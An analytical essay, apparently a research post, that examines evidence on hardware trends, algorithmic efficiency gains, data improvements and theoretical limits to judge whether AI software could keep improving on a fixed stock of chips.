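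The cost of computing is a more worrying limit than the physics of chips. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. Better chips therefore account for a little under half of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, and larger budgets for the rest. Dettmers says that improving GPUs used to cancel out the exponential cost of scaling and no longer do, but they still offset part of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two more years at that pace would take it to about $640 billion a year. Growth that fast may well end within a few years, but the cause would be a shortage of money, so a new computing technology would help only if it were cheaper.

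Rack-level gains show no sign of running out either. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by their arithmetic. Using that index, Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Extra memory and communication therefore allowed each unit of arithmetic to do about 1.8 times as much useful work. That gain comes partly from the chips' own memory and partly from the racks, but it is the kind of improvement that Dettmers expected to fade. In the same month, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its Rubin rack led a new industry benchmark for running agents.

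Dettmers has made a similar forecast before. In a forum comment posted as tim_dettmers when he was a doctoral student, he wrote that chips would hit several hard physical limits "within a couple of years", and that expecting more than two further orders of magnitude of capability was wishful thinking. The limits he listed are real: atoms have a fixed size, a surface can shed only so much heat, and signals cannot travel faster than light. But knowing about these limits has not made it much easier to predict when they will constrain chips.

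### How much of the fall in prices is hardware

The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast. If chips and software had both nearly stopped improving, it would be nearly flat. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell about 13-fold a year, faster than the cost of any other technology they compared it with. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents a question.

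Roodman and Bye say that this is six times faster than the fall in the cost of computing. They are comparing exponential rates, so the cost of computing falls about 1.5-fold a year (1.5 to the sixth power is roughly 11), which agrees with Epoch AI's figure of 49 per cent for chips. Hardware's share of the overall fall depends on how generously one counts it.

| What counts as hardware | Gain per year | Share of a 13-fold fall, in orders of magnitude |
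|---|---|---|
| Average chip price-performance, 2023 to 2025 | 1.5-fold | 16 per cent |
| Price-performance during the switch to Blackwell | 2-fold | 27 per cent |
| The same, plus Li's extra 1.8-fold for memory and links | 3.5-fold | 49 per cent |

The bottom row is a rough upper bound because it combines the best figures from different periods. Even in that row, at least half of the fall comes from something other than better chips.

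Better software doesn't explain all of the fall in AI prices, because profit margins and hardware prices also change. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove changes in profit margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition keeps prices close to cost. After they divided out the falling price of hardware, a gain of about threefold per year remained, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data.

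Multiplying 1.5 for chips by 3 for algorithms gives 4.5-fold a year, well short of 13. Launch premiums could explain much of the difference. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, when the developer that reached it can briefly charge extra, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The later rate's closeness to 4.5 could be a coincidence, since the samples differ, but it suggests that 4- or 5-fold a year is a better estimate of the technical trend than 13. If companies are selling below cost, even that estimate is too high.

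### Whether the transformer is nearly optimal

Dettmers supports this claim by arguing that any such system must both combine pieces of information that are close together and bring in relevant information from further away. The transformer does each in about the simplest way, with one kind of layer for each task. He expects little from rival designs such as state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at all of it, because they address the same problem. He grants that research might still improve how models gather distant information, but with diminishing returns.

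This step has the least evidence of the five. He doesn't say what the optimum is or how far current models are from it, so "close" is hard to assess. The threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is a problem for his argument whether it came from the architecture or from training. If it came from changes to the transformer, the transformer was not close to optimal. If it came from training methods and data, there is plenty of room for improvement even with a nearly optimal architecture. Gundlach and colleagues offer some evidence that the architecture contributed, since mixtures of experts give the best value at moderate and high cost among open-weight models. They warn that those models also tend to be newer, so the architecture may not explain all of their advantage.

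### Exponential resources and runaway improvement

Dettmers argues that linear progress needs exponentially more resources, for two reasons. Physical resources take up space and time, so pooling more of them gets harder. Ideas in one field also overlap, so each new one adds less. His example is physics, where ever more expensive particle accelerators have mostly ruled theories out.

Frontier AI shows the same pattern. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. On the science questions, progress at constant cost was about half as fast as progress overall, so roughly half of the improvement accompanied higher spending. Spending mattered much less for mathematics and software engineering.

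The premise that progress gets exponentially harder is therefore broadly sound, but Dettmers's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose each step of progress takes twice as much research as the last. If a step also makes AI systems efficient enough to do three times as much research on the same chips, the next step may arrive sooner. If they can do only 1.5 times as much, it arrives later. Dettmers doesn't compare the growing difficulty with how fast the loop increases its own resources. Instead, he asserts that chips, architectures and inference software have all almost stopped improving, and those are his weaker premises.

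His conclusion, like Yampolskiy's argument, holds against unlimited self-improvement, which is how he describes the idea he rejects. He also argues that even a superintelligence would not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of high-bandwidth memory. That seems too strong, but delays in this physical work would slow a loop that needs new chips.

Improvements that only "fill gaps" can also have large effects. A threefold increase in throughput like Maxwell's fills a gap in Dettmers's sense, because the B200 could always have run that fast. It also lets the same chips do three times as much AI research, provided the gain carries over to the models that do the research.

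## Where software gains come from and whether they need ever more computing

Better chips account for at most about half of the fall in the cost of AI. Much of the rest comes from better training methods, model designs and data, which would be the only sources of improvement for a self-improvement loop running on a fixed stock of chips. Estimates of how fast they improve range from about 1.6-fold to tenfold a year. The higher figures may not apply when the stock of chips is fixed, because the most valuable inventions gave their full benefit only as training runs grew.

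### What remains after subtracting computing

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They estimate how much models would have improved from extra training computing alone, and attribute the rest of the improvement to software. Suppose that, with unchanged methods, ten times the computing raises a test score by 5 points. If the best score rises by 10 points in two years, that equals the gain from a hundredfold increase in computing. If training runs grew only 16-fold, software supplied the other factor of 6.25, or 2.5 a year. Errors in the researchers' estimates, such as a wrong guess at how much computing a company used, also get counted as software gains or losses.

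For some time, the standard estimate of software gains was threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which researchers at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University fitted a statistical model to data on more than 200 language models. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured AI agents' ability by the length of the software tasks they can complete. They looked at how this length grew with training computing within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same training methods. They attributed the growth that computing didn't explain to better software, and estimated software gains of about 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*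 (2025), which combines many tests into one score, estimates four- or fivefold gains a year, with plausible ranges from almost no progress to tenfold.

Anson Ho, who worked on the threefold estimate, now thinks it is too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, he puts the rate at about tenfold a year. His figure includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and to reason at length before answering. On some tests, the gains from early reasoning models alone were equivalent to using roughly ten times as much computing. He treats the figure as a rough guess, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

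Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain for GPT-2, or about 2.5-fold a year. They use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and keep the target at its 2019 level. The figure therefore leaves out post-training and anything that helps only larger models.

These estimates therefore differ partly because they measure different things. They also share a statistical weakness. Public data on training computing are scarce, and the threefold estimate assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given date. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that this assumption could make extra data look less useful than it is, so that too much progress is attributed to the passage of time. As a first guess, he puts the overstatement at a factor of nine. Dividing the growth rate by nine would turn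 threefold a year into about 13 per cent a year. Controlled experiments, in which researchers train the models themselves, don't depend on this assumption, and the progress they measure is faster than 13 per cent a year but mostly slower than threefold.

Ho finds it hard to reconcile his estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain each year with what developers changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so his estimate implies a millionfold gain between them. Yet both are Transformers, and their algorithms don't look different enough to account for that. He thinks better data explain part of the discrepancy, and that a few inventions became more valuable as training runs grew.

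### What each invention was worth

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual inventions by swapping older components into a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million weights. They measured how much more computing the altered model needed to predict text as well as the original.

| Newer component | What it does | Saving in computing |
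|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after | Keeps signals in a manageable range | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the weights | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Marks each word's position | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the signals inside a layer | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler normalisation formula | Drops one step of the rescaling | 1.09-fold |
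| A different learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | Less than 1.05-fold |

The efficiency gains from separate changes don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold, although multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold drop. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

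They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, which many language models used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. At the smallest scale, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total gain to about 76-fold. The statistical model, by contrast, implied a 22,000-fold gain over roughly a decade.

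Size explains much of the discrepancy. Gundlach and colleagues trained a range of Transformers and LSTMs, the largest with 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each design:

avoidable loss = constant × computing^(−α)

Avoidable loss is the part of the loss that a better model could remove. Some loss always remains because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. At these values, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times the computing with a Transformer and 31,000 times with an LSTM, so each halving makes the Transformer's advantage about 18 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves and estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets.

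The later refinements to the Transformer barely changed the exponent α, which was 0.089 without them, so they save a similar fraction of computing at any size.

A second large gain came from changing how developers used extra computing. Under a rule from 2020, a developer with a hundred times the computing would make the model about 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text. Research on a model called Chinchilla showed in 2022 that the model and the text should grow by about the same factor, which in this case is tenfold each. The old rule wasted little computing in small training runs, but by 2023 following it would have taken 3.7 times as much computing to reach the same performance.

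In the reconstruction, the move to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, a better balance between model size and training text gave 3.7-fold, and everything else gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. If every training run had used 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain would have been only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

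Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new invention. Suppose a company trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers by the same recipe. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them widens as training runs get larger, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

The weakest part of this analysis is the extrapolation, which extends curves based on tiny models about five orders of magnitude beyond them. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. More careful tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. Still, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every sensitivity test.

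The constant twofold gain for mixtures of experts is probably too low, which makes dependence on scale look weaker than it was. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that puts the gain at sevenfold for runs of 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20-fold for runs of 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with the amount of computing.

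### What a fixed stock of chips would do

If capability, C, simply equals effective compute (algorithmic efficiency, A, times training computing, T), better software can make up for any shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Better software helps only until A reaches T.

| Software (A) | Training computing (T) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
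|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it again to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers could make that second improvement, but the company couldn't use it until it had more chips. A tenfold increase in computing would then raise capability a hundredfold, because the better software would already be available.

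The real pattern is less extreme than this, since Gundlach and colleagues found some gains at every size they tested. But if anything like the second formula holds, the prospects of a self-improvement loop on fixed chips depend on whether today's software is already good enough to use all the computing available. The history of the Transformer suggests that software can advance before there is enough computing to benefit fully from it, because most of the Transformer's advantage appeared years after its invention, when training runs had grown.

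Forethought points out that the opposite is also possible, because some methods may become noticeable only when runs reach a certain size. The largest runs are now thousands of times larger than the 2023 budgets that Gundlach and colleagues used, so researchers may have barely begun to find the methods that suit them. If computing power stopped growing today, developers could still do runs that large. On this view, past progress at small scale is a poor guide to what remains to be found at the current scale. This is a reasonable argument for more uncertainty, but nobody has yet shown that many such methods exist.

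Whitfill and colleagues find that halving the growth of computing would halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But their model assumes that computing for experiments, not research labour, drives algorithmic progress. As they acknowledge, this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, so their forecast can't settle whether software gains need ever more computing.

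### Whether researchers would find different methods

Cunningham and colleagues respond to their own toy model by suggesting that researchers may have found methods for large runs because they expected their runs to grow. Companies with rapidly growing data centres had little reason to look for ways to get more from the same amount of computing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for such ways instead, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change.

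*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing used in the papers that introduced them. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the computing that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. A quarter used almost no computing for training, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and needed only brief tests.

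Barnett's list includes the original Transformer, the most scale-dependent invention of the period, which took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. But Barnett measured the computing needed to discover a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how the benefit of a method grows with computing. A fixed stock of chips might therefore allow many discoveries and still limit the benefit of each.

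Barnett's figures are also likely to understate how much computing research takes. They leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at full scale, and they count a minor refinement the same as a major one. The computing used for each innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

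Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models would keep improving if computing power stayed at its current level. They trained small models of two sizes with different combinations of techniques. The techniques they expected to help at any size, including rotary encoding and layer normalisation, together reduced the computing needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The techniques they expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones. A researcher who tested them only on the smaller models might have rejected them.

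The NanoGPT speedrun comes closest to a test of improvement on fixed hardware. In this public contest, people try to train a small model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The model's size and the data stay almost the same. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach used the contest records and earlier versions of the task to estimate progress since 2019. Efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold in seven years. Including gains from better data and better use of data, the total was about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. During the contest, nearly all the improvement came from doing less arithmetic. Getting more speed out of the chips added about 10 per cent.

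The improvements worked almost as well on a model with 1.5 billion weights, although the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, says some are unlikely to scale. Contestants could also borrow ideas from companies with far more computing power. The speedrun shows that efficiency can keep rising for years without a larger model or more hardware, but it doesn't show that small-scale research could have produced every idea by itself.

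A gain of 1.6-fold a year doubles efficiency about every 18 months, while a gain of tenfold a year would double it in under four months. Ho doubts that researchers will easily find methods that give very large gains without more training computing, because they would probably have found them already. The lack of incentive only partly explains why they haven't, since university laboratories and the speedrun's contestants have had good reason to look. Those groups have found steady improvements, but nothing comparable to the Transformer's gains at large scale. However, they are small compared with the research workforce that AI systems might supply.

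### How much of the progress is data

In August 2025, Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* offered a different explanation, that most software gains come from better training data. He compared two open models, Llama 2 and the much more capable Qwen3, and argued that their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection that included vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, similar to the tests used to judge models. He also noted that Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to label data and write examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion. He admitted that his evidence was informal and proposed testing the explanation by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing.

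Patel and Han ran much the same experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They combined model recipes and public data collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying the two gives 44-fold, but switching from the 2019 model and data to those of 2025 cut it only 15-fold, or about 1.57-fold a year. As with the components of the Transformer, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain.

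The result supports Millidge at this scale, but it depends heavily on the benchmarks. The Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 data, probably because the benchmarks consist mainly of questions in ordinary web prose. Selecting data may also matter less for large models. They can absorb more low-quality text, and a heavily filtered collection runs out sooner, so the model has to train on it repeatedly. Patel and Han add that better model designs made large runs possible, which their measure of efficiency doesn't capture.

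Gundlach draws a narrower conclusion from his study of the speedrun. GPT-2's developers had a small collection of text and trained on it many times over. Gundlach suspects that the same amount of better text would have reduced the computing needed only two- to fourfold, and that the rest of the data gain came from having more text and using it well. He finds Millidge's claim more convincing for specialised tests, such as those in advanced mathematics. His co-author Fogelson cautions that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured loss, not performance on tasks, and doesn't claim that data explain the progress it left unaccounted for.

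If Millidge is right, AI systems improving themselves on fixed hardware have more room to improve than the history of model designs suggests. In February 2026, Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. AI systems could also do much of the work of improving data. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past data improvements are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error. They could change a data filter, train a model and check the result.

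Some of these gains would soon run out. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of the web, so the gains from choosing more carefully are limited. Copying from a stronger model is limited too, because it reduces the computing needed for existing abilities without extending the best ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training computing, but only because someone had already trained the larger model.

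The more promising source is practice material for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Cunningham and colleagues think that developers are only beginning to learn how to build this material and that AI systems could help design it. Millidge was more pessimistic. Companies were paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and demonstrate their reasoning, which suggested to him that models still could not learn for themselves. If AI systems can create and check new tasks without those experts, the data will improve as the AI does. Otherwise, self-improvement will need a growing supply of human work, even if it needs no additional chips.

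## How much better software could become on the same chips

Software gains on a fixed stock of chips must have a limit, whether they come from data, training methods or model designs. Davidson and colleagues think better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten trillion times. They compare the computation used to train AI with the computation a brain does while a person learns. None of the figures in the estimate was measured directly, and more cautious assumptions reduce it to five orders of magnitude or fewer.

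### From a human lifetime to 13 orders of magnitude

The estimate starts with the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in a human lifetime of learning, or about 30 years at 10¹⁵ operations per second. In February 2025, Davidson and colleagues projected that training GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the model and the person end up about equally capable, the brain learns with 100,000 times less computation, so software could become at least that much more efficient.

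They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain. Some of that would come from data, since people spend only a small part of their time on focused study and could learn from much better material. The rest would come from algorithms, since the brain is limited by biology, people have to coordinate through language, and evolution searches blindly. People also differ a lot in ability, which suggests the typical brain is well short of the best possible one. The total is 9 to 17 orders, with a midpoint of 13.

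| Line of the estimate | Figure | What it rests on | Pessimistic choice | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime's learning | 10²⁴ FLOP | A rough estimate of the brain's speed | 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 |
| Training a comparable model | 10²⁹ FLOP | A projection of past growth | 10²⁷ FLOP | 11 |
| Improving on the brain | 4 to 12 orders | Judgement, with reasons but no breakdown | 4 orders | 9 |

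Each total comes from changing one line and keeping the others. The pessimistic figure for the brain is the top of a range that Jacob Cannell, an engineer, gives in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. The pessimistic figure for the model assumes half the growth that Davidson and colleagues projected after GPT-4, which Cannell thinks took perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP to train. With all three pessimistic choices, five orders of magnitude remain, one between the model and the brain and four beyond the brain. If nothing can improve on the brain, only a tenfold gain is left. At a steady threefold gain a year, 13 orders of magnitude would take 27 years, five would take about ten, and one would take two.

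The gap between models and the brain is better supported than the further gain, because brains exist and nobody has built the machines that the further gain depends on. But the brain's hardware differs from a GPU's. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, stores a value and computes with it in the same place, while a GPU has to fetch its numbers from memory. Cannell's estimate for the brain ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, mostly because he is unsure how much this difference matters. Up to two of the first five orders of magnitude may therefore come from the brain's hardware, and no software could recover them on today's chips.

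The comparison also assumes equal results, but some of a leading model's extra computing goes into learning far more facts and languages than any one person knows.

### Whether the brain is already close to the best

Cannell uses the same comparison to argue the opposite, that better software has no large gap to close. He estimates that training GPT-4 took about as much computing as a human lifetime of learning, and he calls GPT-4 "proto-AGI". He is arguing against the idea, popularized by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude within hours or days.

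Cannell makes his argument about hardware in an earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*. He calculates that a synapse needs about 100,000 charge carriers to multiply with 8-bit precision, because its analogue signal is noisy. The brain's synapses and wiring would then need between one and two watts, and the whole brain uses about ten. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that a conventional machine of its size could do. GPUs are also approaching their limits, so a machine that matched the brain would already have used up most of the possible improvement.

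He argues that evolution tried designs for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in separate lineages, and that human researchers then also arrived at large neural networks that learn from experience. A design many orders of magnitude better would have to lie somewhere that neither evolution nor researchers have searched. He compares this to video games, where programmers soon learned what each new machine could do, and no engineer, however clever, will get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari.

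*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the energy figures. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers by erasing 16 bits at Landauer's minimum energy, using about 19,000 times less energy than Cannell's figure for a synapse. Moving a bit, unlike erasing one, has no minimum energy requirement. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, and he is right that real multipliers use far more energy than that minimum.

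The energy dispute has little to do with software, though. Commenters on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* pointed out that an AI rewriting its own code only needs to do the same work in fewer operations, which doesn't require changing the thermodynamics of its chips. Cannell told them that his case on software was "softer and less quantitative", and cited his record of predicting that larger neural networks would keep getting better. *Brain Efficiency* lists software efficiency among the topics it does not directly address.

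Efficiency also depends on what is scarce. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* uses birds and planes to argue that a design can be excellent by one measure and poor by another. Cannell concludes that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be when limited to 10 watts, a radius of 10 centimetres and about 10 billion moments of experience. A data centre has none of those limits, and it can copy what one model learns to thousands of others.

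Cannell concedes that the brain is probably inefficient at tasks that became important only recently, such as multiplying large numbers. AI research is just as recent. He also estimated that language models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance, though he thinks the comparison favours the brain because it also learns from sight and touch.

His case is good against a leap within days, which is what he set out to refute, but much weaker against a large gain over several years. Progress has been fairly smooth, as he expected, but at threefold a year it comes to more than thirtyfold since GPT-4's release in 2023, which is a lot for a design he called "probably about as good as it gets".

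### Ceilings on each part

The possible speedup varies widely between parts of the software, so a single overall figure leaves out important differences. A routine that already runs at half the chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. If it takes a tenth of the total running time, even an infinitely fast version would speed up the whole program by only 11 per cent.

The software gains with known ceilings are fairly small. Perfect utilisation would make leading training runs about five times faster, and going from 8-bit to 1-bit numbers would make them another eight times faster, if each halving of the number of bits doubled the speed without reducing accuracy. The combined speedup would be about 40-fold, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, on very generous assumptions.

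Once code makes full use of the chip, further gains have to come from methods that learn more from each operation. These methods have no known limit and have already improved by orders of magnitude, though most of that improvement came as training runs grew. An AI system that only tunes code to fit the chip will therefore soon run out of improvements to make, but one that finds better ways to train might not.

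### Designs that avoid the work

A new architecture can get round a hardware limit by making the slow operation unnecessary. It usually needs more of something else in return.

| Change | Work it avoids | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Running each token through the whole network | Memory to hold all the experts |
| Sparse attention | Comparing each token with every earlier one | The chance of skipping a token that mattered |
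| State-space model | Rereading the earlier text | Exact recall of details |
| Fewer bits per number | Arithmetic time and memory traffic | Precision |
| Learning during use | Waiting for the next training run to take in a lesson | The risk of overwriting older knowledge |

A mixture-of-experts layer with 32 sub-networks, or experts, that sends each token through only one of them can hold 32 times as many weights as an ordinary layer that does the same arithmetic. This extra capacity produces the sevenfold and 20-fold savings that Forethought cites. The chips still have to store every expert and pass tokens between them, so the design saves arithmetic but uses more memory and communication.

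Using fewer bits per number has a smaller but well-measured effect. NVIDIA nearly doubled training speed by moving from 8 bits to 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, too few to cover the whole range of a model's weights, so the software stores a separate scaling factor for each small block of numbers. The same 16 values can then represent large numbers in one block and small ones in another.

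The most computation that better software could save on attention, the step in which a Transformer draws on earlier text, depends on the length of the text. For each token, the model computes a score against every earlier token, turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. In a standard Transformer as wide as GPT-3, which represents each token with 12,288 numbers, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else combined once there are about 74,000 earlier tokens.

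| Earlier tokens | Attention's share of the arithmetic | Gain if attention cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 7,400 | 9 per cent | 1.1-fold |
| 74,000 | 50 per cent | 2-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 93 per cent | 15-fold |

Attention could take less computation because most comparisons barely affect the result. A token's weight grows exponentially with its score, so a token that scores 20 below the best match gets about two billionths of the best match's weight. A model could skip nearly all the comparisons if it could identify the high-scoring tokens in advance.

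Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, give an algorithm that exploits this without assuming anything about the text. For n tokens and vectors of d numbers, its running time grows roughly as n raised to the power

2 − 2/(k + 1), where k is d/2 rounded down.

With vectors of two or three numbers, the time attention takes is almost proportional to the length of the text. With four or five, it grows as the length to the power 4/3. But attention in large models commonly compares vectors of 128 numbers, for which the power is 1.97. For a million tokens, that would be at most 1.5 times faster than the standard method, whose time grows as the square of the length, before counting overheads that also depend on the dimension. Larger savings depend on regularities in real text or on accepting a worse approximation.

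### Believed limits and proved ones

Mathematicians could in principle prove how much more efficient algorithms can become. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post, argues that no AI can find an algorithm that uses less computation than the minimum a task requires, but adds that we know few of these minimums. For most problems, computer scientists had only conjectures about the minimum, based on decades of failed attempts to find better algorithms. AI systems disproved several of these conjectures in the autumn of 2026.

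One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and researchers had built much of the theory of algorithms on the assumption that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it from 2 to 1.9992. The paper also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

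On a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, even if the new method has no overhead. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the saving to reach half. Other results also bring little or no gain at practical sizes. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) describes a method for multiplying large numbers that gets below a bound most experts thought optimal. Vitalik Buterin explains that method in *What AI math is like* (2026) and calls most of the new algorithms "galactic", because their overheads are too large for them to matter at any practical size.

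An extreme case involves the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to find values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved it in October with an algorithm that beats every bound of the conjectured kind on large enough problems. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm still tries every possibility on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions.

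The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about n log n operations. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the minimum is about n times the square root of log n. Earlier proofs that n log n was necessary all restricted the calculation in some way, for example by banning large constants, and removing the restriction lowered the limit. For a million samples, the gain is at most four- or fivefold before overheads. This figure also leaves out the time spent moving data, which dominates in practice.

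The other result is about matrix multiplication, the main operation in training and running neural networks. The usual method takes n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. By 2024, researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37 in theory, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. The minimum is 2.25, so the experts had been too optimistic, unlike on 3SUM, where they had been too pessimistic.

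Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, gives a minimum of n^2.25 / 2 multiplications for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, for every size n. For 10,000-by-10,000 tables, that is 500 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for the usual method. The proof therefore leaves room for a gain of up to 2,000-fold at that size, but it doesn't supply a practical algorithm that comes near it.

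None of this makes AI training faster today. It also doesn't establish a minimum amount of computing for training, because a training run doesn't have to carry out any particular multiplication exactly. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, saves computing by skipping most of the multiplications. A proof of a minimum would have to cover every possible way of producing an equally capable model, and no such proof exists.

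The results show that a long record of failure proves little about a limit. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other algebraic identities and failed. Claude's algorithm builds on work from the early 1980s. This counts against Cannell's view that any better design must be very hard to find, and against Dettmers's claim that the transformer is near the best that physics allows. But an improvement of 0.0008 in an exponent is no evidence that better software could improve AI training by 13 orders of magnitude.

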